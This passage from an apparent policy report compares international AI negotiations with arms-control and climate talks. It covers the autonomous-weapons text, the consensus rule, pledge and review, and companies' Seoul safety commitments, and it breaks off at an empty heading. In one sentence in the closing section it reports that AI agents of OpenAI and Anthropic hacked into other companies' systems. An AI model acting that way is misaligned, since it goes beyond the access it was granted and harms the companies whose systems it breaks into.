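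Critics broadly agree on what the final round removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changing widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but governments made similar complaints. Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control.

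Readers can check some of these claims against earlier drafts. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, an expert group, is the version of 18 December 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commented on a later draft from July in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | What happened |
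|---|---|---|
| Design and development | December: states must take the prohibitions into account in "design, development, and use" | Human Rights Watch says the references to design and development are gone |
| Which law applies | December: human control ensures compliance with "international law", especially the law of war | Human Rights Watch says only the law of war remains |
| Ethics | December: "due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed in the final round |
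| Reliability | July: systems must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Removed in the final round |
| Targets | December: states should restrict use to "military objects" | Already missing in July, according to the ICRC |

The words on reliability do not appear in the December draft, so supporters of stricter rules must have got them into the text during the first half of 2026, then lost them in September. The narrowing to the law of war is less certain, because In den Bosch described the final text as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which many lawyers would take to include some human rights law.

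The drafters also rewrote the definition. The December version covered a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In the final version, the weapons and components need only be "operating together", but the system must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari illustrates the change with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could be said to operate together. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided words that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts this and expects the question to come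 back in any later negotiation.

The text still has more content than most AI declarations. It contains the first definition of these weapons that the convention's parties have agreed on. It says that complying with the law requires human judgement and control, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. The American delegate praised the definition and the passages on human control. The ICRC had called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations even though it already lacked the limit on targets, so the treaty's supporters had accepted one round of concessions before the final one.

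They used the text to ask for a negotiating mandate at the convention's review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed one. According to TPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), so the question that states set aside in 2023 is still open. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

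Campaigners mainly blame the consensus rule. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the conference, Verity Coyle accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where countries can vote, had backed a call for treaty negotiations. But South Africa, which also wanted a treaty, warned against moving the talks to another forum, and South Korea wanted all the major states involved. A treaty without Russia or the United States would leave out two of the countries developing the weapons.

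### A faster text at the UN

The General Assembly had an easier task with resolution 79/325, which set up the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue. Governments had already promised in the Global Digital Compact to create both, so they only had to negotiate how the two would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks and circulated a zero draft in March 2025, followed by several revisions. The negotiation took about five months from the zero draft.

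The successive drafts had to settle how the UN would choose the panel's 40 experts, how long they would serve and what they could examine. Under the final text, they serve for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports are to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The rules are precise, but they govern the UN's own work and require nothing of developers or armies. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote, though any government that considered holding out knew that the others could have voted.

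### A missile code and a space code

Two older codes on military technology began similarly but had different outcomes. The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation began in the Missile Technology Control Regime, about 30 countries that coordinate controls on missile exports. Its members discussed an outline in Helsinki in October 2000, then opened the text to other countries at meetings in Paris and Madrid in 2002. By November 2002, 93 states were ready to subscribe. They promised to show restraint in developing ballistic missiles, report on their programmes each year and give notice of launches.

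China, India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all stayed out at the start, although they were among the countries whose missiles mattered most. The sponsors went ahead without them, and India joined in 2016.

The European Union also wrote the first draft of a code on space activities among its own members. The draft asked states to limit debris, avoid damaging satellites and notify one another of risky manoeuvres. EU governments approved it in December 2008 and revised it over the following years, but did not hold large consultations with other countries until 2012 and 2013. In January 2012 the United States said it would not sign the European draft as it stood but would help develop an international code.

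Countries objected to both the wording of the EU's draft code of conduct for space activities and the procedure for negotiating it. Some delegations feared that a reference to self-defence could justify attacks on satellites. When the EU convened more than 100 countries in New York in July 2015 to negotiate a final text, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa argued that such talks needed a UN mandate. The meeting became another consultation, and the EU's initiative ended there.

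The EU could have opened its code to willing states, as the missile exporters had done. But a code without Russia and China would have left out two of the main users of space, whose satellites and debris cross the orbits other countries use. A host that needs particular countries to sign should probably ask them about the procedure before it finishes the text. Britain will clearly have the right to convene the talks because it will hold the G20 presidency, but members could still object to a compact that British officials had worked out mainly with allies and companies.

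### A treaty that was no slower

A voluntary text is not always quicker to negotiate than a binding one. The committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty, first met in April 2022, and ministers adopted the treaty 25 months later. The voluntary Hague missile code took just as long. The convention took 56 months from the first step, but a preparatory committee spent more than two years of that studying whether a treaty was needed and what it might contain.

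The Council's 46 members negotiated with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. They argued mainly about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to, while the United States and some others wanted it to deal mainly with governments' own use of AI. Under the compromise, every party must apply the treaty's duties to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party may either apply the same duties or address the risks by other appropriate means.

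The negotiators also left national defence out of the treaty and exempted activities that protect national security. Governments were least likely to accept binding rules on these subjects, so excluding them helped the negotiators reach a binding agreement.

### Why governments hold out

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon offered an explanation for long negotiations. Two governments may both want an agreement but prefer different versions. Each can hold out in the hope that the other gives way first, though neither has the benefits of an agreement in the meantime. The government that outlasts the other gets its preferred terms for as long as the agreement remains in force, so both will hold out longer if they expect it to last.

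The longer a government expects a text to last, the longer it can rationally hold out for its preferred wording. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a government loses 10 points for each month without an agreement and gains one extra point for each month that a text with its preferred wording is in force. If it expects the text to last a year, that wording is worth 12 points, so it has reason to hold out for only a little over a month. Over 20 years the same wording would be worth 240 points, and the government could rationally wait up to two years to get it.

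Downs and colleagues argue that governments keep agreements when they value future cooperation. Fearon argues that caring more about the future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can also make it harder to reach.

The host of the next summit usually writes a new declaration, so governments can accept a disappointing sentence at Bletchley and try again in Seoul. The weapons text was also voluntary, but delegations expected its definition to reappear in a treaty, and In den Bosch said it was meant "to withstand the test of time". Delegations therefore had reason to bargain as though they were writing law.

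Delay hurt some states more than others. Russia saw no need for new rules, so it lost little from a year without them. Austria feared that armies would adopt the weapons before any rules were agreed. When the mandate was about to expire, the states that most wanted a text had more to lose from failure. The late deletions are consistent with this, though governments' private instructions to their negotiators might point to a different explanation.

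In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam pointed out that diplomats have to negotiate terms with other governments and also get them accepted at home, by a parliament, ministries, companies or voters. He called the set of agreements that would be accepted at home the "win-set". Negotiators can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also help a negotiator resist concessions by truthfully saying that the defence ministry, for example, will not accept them.

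Voluntary texts don't need a ratification vote, but ministries still have to approve them. The American defence department's policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so American diplomats could more easily accept a text about judgement than one that required every operator to exercise direct control. The final version mentions both judgement and control, and Italy's delegate said that people may exercise them "directly or indirectly". In the space talks, some members of Congress objected that a code, being voluntary, could limit American military programmes without the Senate's approval.

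### Size, detail and military stakes

The number of parties explains only a few of the differences in the table. Seven countries finished the Hiroshima code in five months, helped by wording they could reuse, and consensus among the convention's 128 parties took 34 months. But the UN's 193 members needed only 11 months for their resolution, while UNESCO's 193 needed two years for a much longer text. UNESCO's text gave advice on subjects from education to health, which took time to draft even where governments agreed.

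Specific texts do not always take longer. The missile code calls for exact notices before launches, but governments finished it in about the same time as the more general UNESCO recommendation. The subject of the detail seems to matter more than the amount, since governments quickly settled detailed rules for a UN panel. Monitoring's effect on timing is hard to assess because few drafters tried to include it. The G7 saved time by leaving monitoring until after its code was finished, but the weapons text was slow even though it created no body to check compliance.

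Military stakes best fit the differences in how long the voluntary texts took. The missile code took 25 months, the weapons code took 34, and the space code failed after 79. The other five voluntary texts each took 24 months or less. Drafters seem aware of this, since the UN resolution, the Council of Europe's treaty and the Paris summit statement all leave out military uses.

Even here, the decision rule may explain part of the delay. The REAIM summits on military AI produced a blueprint in September 2024 and a more detailed text 17 months later, in February 2026. The second text covers much of the same ground as the Geneva text and took half as long, but only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it at the summit, and the United States and China declined. Both accepted the Geneva text, as did Russia, but including all three required the extra time and the late deletions.

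Changes of government can interrupt talks, as when Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. The United States also changed presidents halfway through the weapons talks and within three months of the Helsinki meeting on missiles, yet both texts survived. Long negotiations span more elections, so delay also makes a change of government during the talks more likely.

Nine selected cases are too few to isolate any of these causes. The military texts, for example, also involved rivals with large armies, older disputes and, in Geneva, a strict consensus rule. The selection also leaves out proposals that governments dropped before any draft was public. If many of those were voluntary codes, the table makes agreement look quicker and more likely than it is.

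Britain's 14 months are slightly longer than the median for the adopted texts. The most encouraging precedent is the G20's own AI principles, which ministers adopted on 9 June 2019, 18 days after the OECD adopted the principles on which they were based. Russia and China accepted the G20 principles. A British text that stayed close to agreed wording could also move quickly, but rules on stopping or delaying dangerous models would affect military and commercial interests that the 2019 principles did not. Domestic politics may also change during the talks. France elects a new president in April 2027, and Argentina votes in October, a month before the leaders are due in Manchester.

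## What climate negotiations teach, and where the comparison fails

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and nearly every country has taken part in the talks held under it. The treaty's members have met almost every year since 1995 at the Conference of the Parties, or COP. They have tried binding targets for rich countries, a deal among a few leaders, and targets that every country chooses for itself. People who design AI agreements often borrow from these talks, but nobody planned how the talks make decisions.

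### The voting rule that never passed

UN conferences usually aim for consensus and vote if that fails. Officials drafted such a rule for the first COP, in Berlin in 1995. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) explains why governments never adopted it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus so that they could block a stronger treaty. American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry advised them and openly passed them notes during meetings.

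The oil exporters had some help from rich countries in opposing voting. The United States and France wanted consensus on financial decisions, because the countries receiving the money would outvote the donors. The climate convention also required governments to adopt the rules of procedure by consensus, so opponents of voting could block any rule that allowed it.

UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996) shows two versions of draft Rule 42 still in brackets. One would let a two-thirds majority decide most matters as a last resort, while the other would require consensus on all substantive matters except financial ones. Governments agreed to apply all the draft rules except this one, and they still do. In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed adding a voting rule by amending the convention itself, which three-quarters of the parties can do, but too few countries supported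 them.

Governments have never defined consensus in the UN climate talks, so chairs have decided how many objections are enough to block a decision. In Copenhagen in 2009, six objectors were enough to block a text. A year later in Cancún, the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia, saying that "consensus does not mean unanimity". In Doha in 2012, the chair ignored an objection from Russia, backed by Belarus and Ukraine. Russia then demanded a debate on decision-making, and the dispute stopped one of the negotiating bodies from working for a whole session in 2013.

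The G20 has no charter, so Britain could face the same question in Manchester. It could hardly overrule the United States as Espinosa overruled Bolivia. Other countries could cut their emissions without Bolivia, but an AI code that the United States rejected would not cover most of the world's frontier AI development. Britain would do better to find out early, rather than on the last night, whether members would let a text go ahead without one of them, as they did in South Africa in 2025.

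### Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris

Negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol agreed targets together and wrote them into a treaty. Harstad (2023), in *International Climate Action*, counts 37 countries that accepted legally binding cuts, averaging 5 per cent. Developing countries had no targets, since rich countries had caused most of the warming and could better afford to act. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, partly because China and India had no targets, and Canada later withdrew. Within about ten years China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter, and the treaty limited neither country's emissions.

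Governments hoped to replace Kyoto with a broader agreement in Copenhagen in 2009. When the formal talks stalled, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a short text, the Copenhagen Accord. It set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C and invited countries to submit their own targets. Countries that had not been in the room complained about how the leaders had written it. Because of six objections, the conference only took note of the accord rather than adopting it. Governments adopted many of its main ideas in Cancún the following year.

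Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, all parties set their own targets, called nationally determined contributions. Every five years they must submit new ones, each more ambitious than the last. They also report their progress, which experts and other governments review. Every five years, they assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake".

| | Kyoto, 1997 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
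|---|---|---|---|
| Who has targets | 37 countries | Countries that choose to submit one | All parties |
| Who sets them | Negotiators together | Each government | Each government |
| Legal duty | To meet the target | None | To submit a target and report on progress, but not to meet the target |
| What the United States did | Signed but never ratified | Helped to write it | Joined, then left twice |

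Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses the level of its own target, but it has a treaty duty to submit targets and report on them. If G20 leaders copied this pledge-and-review system in a non-binding compact, governments would have no such duty and could stop reporting.

### Whether review makes countries do more

*An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the Paris design on 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 39 groups of five. Each student received five black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every chip contributed paid each member 5 cents. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Above 50, each chip reduced the risk of that loss by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A group had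 only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without giving up some of its €1 red chips.

A student who contributed a red chip above the threshold lost €1 and gained 45 cents, from the 5-cent payment and a 40-cent reduction in the expected loss. The group as a whole gained €2.25. The students were therefore best off as a group if everyone contributed everything, but each could do better by holding back.

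The groups first chose a target. Then each student pledged an amount, and they contributed in two rounds. The targets and pledges were not binding. Ten groups played without a review. In the others, students graded each other from 1 ("very good") to 6 ("insufficient"), either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's money.

Groups that expected a review at the end contributed 19 per cent more on average than groups without one, and their average risk of disaster was 62 per cent instead of 84. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine if review had no effect. Reviews at the two earlier points made no clear difference to contributions. Review had a stronger effect on what students said they would do. They pledged more, and in two of the three versions they also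 set clearly higher targets.

Students who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. One or two free-riders could ruin a group's chances, because the others cut their contributions in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that governments should keep pledge and review but add other measures.

Countries differ from students in ways that could help or hurt cooperation. Governments care about their reputations, and voters and campaigners may hold them to their promises. But the students could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while climate pledges are hard to compare because governments express them in different terms, such as total emissions or emissions per unit of output.

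Economic theory also gives reason for caution. Bård Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018) models negotiators who each choose their own contribution, after which everyone has to accept the whole set. Because a rejection would cause delay, they take some account of what others want, but they do so to differing degrees, and the resulting pledges are inefficient. But when experimenters tested a simplified version of the model, pledge and review helped in every setting they tried, perhaps because cooperative players could check their partners' intentions without risk. Pledge and review may work better when the others can reject a poor set of pledges than when they can only give it a low rating.

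### What the pledges add up to

The UN Environment Programme assesses each year how far national pledges would limit warming. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest estimates, published in October. The Paris goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C.

| If governments... | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
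| Also meet their latest pledges | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, while the pathway with the least overshoot of 1.5°C requires a 45 per cent cut. The UN's climate secretariat, which measures from 2019, expects a cut of 6 per cent by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets, according to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed* (2026). Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60 per cent. The secretariat's figures for the pledges are lower because emissions have risen since 2019, so the same level in 2035 is a smaller cut from 2019 than from 2025.

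The outlook was worse before the Paris Agreement. When governments adopted it, expected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). Forecasters then also expected emissions to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035, according to allAfrica's *Global Emissions Could Fall 12 Percent By 2035 Under Current Climate Pledges* (2025). It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement, because wind and solar power have become much cheaper and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it.

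Governments take part in the process, though often late. Fewer than a third had submitted their latest pledges by the end of September 2025. By August 2026, 154 parties had done so, and 90 per cent of parties said the first global stocktake had informed their pledges, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026). The stocktake's influence is self-reported, but the pattern resembles the laboratory result, in which review affected pledges more than contributions.

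Projected warming under current policies and under pledges differs by only 0.2°C, which suggests that many governments mostly pledge what they already plan to do. The gap is small partly because of the American withdrawal, which led the UN to replace the US pledge in its calculations with current American policies. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) quotes an assessment author as saying that the withdrawal and revised data on past emissions had made this year's outlook worse than last year's.

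### How governments approve the science

In 1988 the UN set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has since published six major assessments. Scientists review existing research and write long reports, and governments and outside experts comment on the drafts. The authors then draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates review with them line by line and must approve by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without line-by-line edits.

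This procedure gives governments a stake in the findings. If a minister disputes a sentence at a COP, others can remind her that her own officials approved it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researchers Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who consider shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on climate change and biodiversity.

But approval is slow, and it lets governments remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, though the information stayed in the underlying report. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought consensus had left the panel open to pressure from governments that preferred low risk estimates. They expected an AI panel to face similar pressure, since developers have strong commercial and political reasons to make their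 systems look safe.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that governments will act on the findings, or even welcome them. In 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the COP in Katowice, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia refused to let the conference "welcome" the report, as Depledge notes.

Researchers have proposed AI bodies modelled on the IPCC since at least 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to assess questions such as military uses and the effects of regulation. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, does not need governments to approve each line. Its writers decide the content themselves, so they can publish faster and more bluntly, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say it never agreed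 to it. The same is true of any panel whose reports governments do not approve, which may include the UN's new panel on AI.

Britain could get some of the benefit of both by asking G20 governments to approve only a page or two, perhaps a list of dangerous capabilities that experts agree are measurable, and leaving the rest to scientists. Pouget and Dennis recommend several complementary reports by different contributors, because countries have different priorities and expertise. Separate reports would also make it harder for one government to weaken all the evidence.

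A slow scientific panel would be a bigger problem for AI than for climate. National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* reports that governments may not have the IPCC's next assessment in time for the 2028 stocktake. A climate assessment remains largely valid for several years, but an account of what the best AI models can do may be out of date within months.

### Failure in Antalya

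COP31, held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, showed how the consensus rule works now. Türkiye, the host, and Australia, which led the negotiations, drafted the Antalya Pact, a general political statement meant to sit above the conference's detailed decisions. The talks ran almost 50 hours over, and governments still could not agree on the pact, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

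Countries that wanted a stronger text blocked the pact. The final draft accepted that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, although governments had agreed in 2023 to move away from them. The European Union, Britain, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the EU rejected the argument that consensus could justify a weak outcome.

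Sources in the presidency gave a different account, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, but the EU had then objected to passages on trade. The presidency had reason to spread the blame, but the two accounts could both be accurate, because it tried three compromise texts and the parties may have been describing different ones.

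The Antalya Pact lost support because it was too weak. Britain gave the same reason for refusing the Paris AI statement in 2025, and British officials could face that objection themselves in Manchester. If they drop a passage on outside testing to keep the United States' support, Germany or Canada may decide they would rather have no compact than one without substance.

According to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, the conference still adopted 46 decisions on narrower subjects, including new arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt. The negotiators had separated these decisions from the political statement, so they could be adopted even though the statement failed. Britain could, for example, separate a common form for reporting AI incidents from the compact, so that technology ministers could approve the form even if leaders did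 not agree on the compact.

### An AI pledge with 11 governments

On 16 November, Türkiye and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, launched the Antalya AI Pledge at COP31. The pledge, open to governments, companies and other organisations, covers AI's effects on the environment, not the safety of models. WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026) lists four areas in which signatories promise voluntary action: cleaner and more efficient infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, reporting of environmental impacts, and help for developing countries in using AI against climate change.

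The COP31 AI pledge had 90 supporters at its launch, but only nine were countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). By early December, 11 governments had joined. Discover Magazine (2026) lists them as Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Türkiye and Uganda. Four are G20 members. The United States, China and Britain are not among them, and Alibaba is the only large technology company that has signed.

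Few governments joined the pledge, although it imposed no legal duty and none of them could veto it. The troubles of COP31 cannot fully explain this, because about 80 countries backed a voluntary Turkish initiative on electrification at the same conference, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*. Some governments may not have had time to decide, and the ITU will accept signatures until COP32 in November 2027. But governments and companies also have little reason to sign a text that requires little of them. Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, said the pledge set the right direction but lacked the accountability mechanisms to steer countries and companies.

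### Who needs to take part

Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, so a climate agreement needs broad membership to work. Even the G20 accounts for only three-quarters of emissions. Frontier AI development is far more concentrated, so most countries matter to a code mainly because its rules affect their citizens and because they may host developers later.

The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for some countries but not others, and that division soon became outdated. A British draft could avoid planning only for today's AI leaders by applying duties to any developer whose model exceeds a stated level of capability, wherever the developer is based. A country without such developers could accept the rule with no immediate burden, and the rule would already cover any that appeared there later.

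Leaving a major country out may also do more harm in AI than in climate. Emissions add up, so every tonne that a country avoids helps, even if others do nothing. This is partly why pledge and review is worth having even though the pledges fall short. With some AI dangers, if nine developers secure a dangerous model and a tenth lets criminals copy it, the care of the nine may achieve very little. American withdrawal has damaged the Paris process, but the process still covers most of the world's emissions. An AI code would lose most of its coverage if the United States left.

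Private companies complicate pledges further, because a government usually cannot tell how safe a model is unless the developer gives it access. Factories and power stations are often private too, but a government can estimate their emissions from fuel records and can tax or regulate fuel. Governments that want to copy pledge and review for AI should therefore promise things they control, such as a budget for a testing institute or a law that gives evaluators access before release. Other governments could check a year later whether the money or the law existed, even if they could not measure the risk.

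### Paying poorer countries

Climate negotiators have learned that poorer countries want money in return for their support, and that vague promises cause arguments later. In 2025 governments agreed to triple funding for adaptation by 2035. In Antalya they could not agree on the baseline or how to track progress, so nobody can say exactly what the target requires. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that donors offered the Adaptation Fund about $50 million, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029.

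The Montreal Protocol on ozone has a better record. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, available substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and financial and technical help that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. That money paid directly for cuts in chemical use that factories in those countries would not otherwise have made.

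In AI, paying developing countries would not make many frontier models safer, because few of those countries build them. The money would mainly pay for local-language tests and incident teams, which a donor country's finance minister may find harder to defend than a climate payment that removes a measurable amount of pollution. Developing countries may also ask the same donors for climate money and AI money in the same month, because COP32 is due to end in Addis Ababa on 19 November 2027, eight days before leaders meet in Manchester.

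If Britain wants to avoid repeating the argument over climate adaptation funding, it should name an amount, a starting year and the donors. António Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity so far has an amount but no starting year or donors.

### Meeting again next year

Climate talks continue even when a session fails to reach agreement, because draft Rule 16 automatically puts any unfinished item on the agenda of the next session. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* gives an example from 2026, when negotiators could not finish a text on adaptation and sent it on to Antalya. There, governments agreed to further work on indicators of how well countries prepare for climate impacts.

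The rule can also keep an issue on the agenda when nobody expects agreement. Every year, for example, the host still consults governments on adopting the rules of procedure. But a government that blocks a text one year knows it will have to discuss the subject again, and the countries that wanted the text can prepare for that discussion.

The G20 has no equivalent for AI. Its next presidency can drop a subject, as the United States did with much of South Africa's agenda. G20 leaders could decide in Manchester that ministers will review the compact every year, whoever holds the presidency. That would not bind later hosts, but a host that cancelled the review would have to explain why.

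Governments would also have to meet more often than every five years, the interval at which countries set climate targets under the Paris Agreement. That interval suits power stations that run for decades, but five years before the Manchester summit's opening date, OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. A pledge on testing methods might need revising every year, so governments would need a way to update the technical details without renegotiating the compact.

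### The case for other models

Some writers think climate is the wrong model, or an incomplete one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* draws useful lessons from climate negotiations but argues that AI develops faster, involves more diverse actors and affects competition more immediately, so it may need new kinds of institutions. The point about diverse actors is debatable for frontier safety, since only a few companies build the most capable models, but it is stronger when applied to the many businesses and individuals who use or modify those models.

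Measurement may be a greater difficulty. Climate negotiators can express most emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent. Even so, UN scientists could not tell whether global emissions rose or fell in 2025. They estimated a drop of 0.1 billion tonnes, to 58.4 billion, but the estimate was too uncertain to settle the question. AI risks have no common unit. A model might pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons and fail one on cyberattacks, and evaluators cannot add the results into a national total. Governments could use a global stocktake for AI to compare what each had done, but not to measure how much danger remained.

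*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks instead to international security agreements, because states value AI for military purposes. A country that emits more than it pledged gains some money, while a country that secretly develops a stronger military AI system may gain an advantage over its rivals. Countries therefore have more reason to cheat on an AI agreement, and more reason to demand proof that others are complying. But inspection is riskier, since it could reveal what a system can do or how to copy it. The study's priorities for further research include how to verify compliance and respond to violations. The Paris process leaves both largely to expert review and peer pressure.

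Arms control also has weaknesses as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that governments do not agree on the risks of AI as they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. It also describes proposals to combine features of several institutions, including the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Britain could do the same, drawing on climate negotiations for annual reports, funding and shared science, where countries lose little by being open. Tests of unreleased AI models would need an approach closer to arms control, with fewer participants and strict limits on what inspectors may take away.

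## What companies promise at summits and how promises are checked

Governments can sign a code on AI safety, but developers control most of what it would govern: the model weights, the test results and the engineers who can change how a system behaves. A state that promises independent testing must either require developers by law to cooperate or persuade them to. Most governments have relied on persuasion. In the Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, 28 countries and the EU affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but no developer signed it.

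Governments also depend on companies for information. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If states agree to report such incidents to one another, they will often need a company to notice the problem and admit it first.

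Executives have attended summits as guests, helped write texts and signed promises of their own. Some now also have permanent seats. In July 2026 the ITU helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members. Tanner and colleagues report that they include the presidents or prime ministers of countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, as well as executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The commission's first priority is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, so it deals little with frontier safety.

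### Sixteen companies in Seoul

The most detailed promises companies have made at a summit are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024. Britain and South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, agreed on them with 16 companies, and no other government had to approve the text. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later.

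Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, before the next summit in Paris. A developer might worry, for example, that its next model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Under the commitments, it should assess that risk before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should set a threshold, meaning the amount of help that would make the risk intolerable unless reduced. It should also explain how it would stay below the threshold, perhaps by filtering requests or guarding the weights more closely, and what it would do if a model crossed it. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

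That promise is stricter than anything in the G7's Hiroshima code. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate. So two developers could find the same danger in similar models, and one could cancel its release while the other went ahead, without either breaking its promise. Companies may also withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

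METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten were among the original 16, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were not on METR's list ten months after the deadline.

The deadline agreed at the Seoul summit very likely caused at least some companies to publish their safety frameworks when they did. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks between 3 and 10 February 2025, and the deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February. Four companies are unlikely to have finished separate documents in the same week for unrelated reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only four days,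 so their compliance is not evidence that the commitments worked.

Later frameworks are harder to interpret because companies may be publishing them only to obey the law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish one. The Seoul commitments may deserve some credit for that law too, because companies had already shown they could write the kind of document it requires.

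### Anthropic's pause pledge

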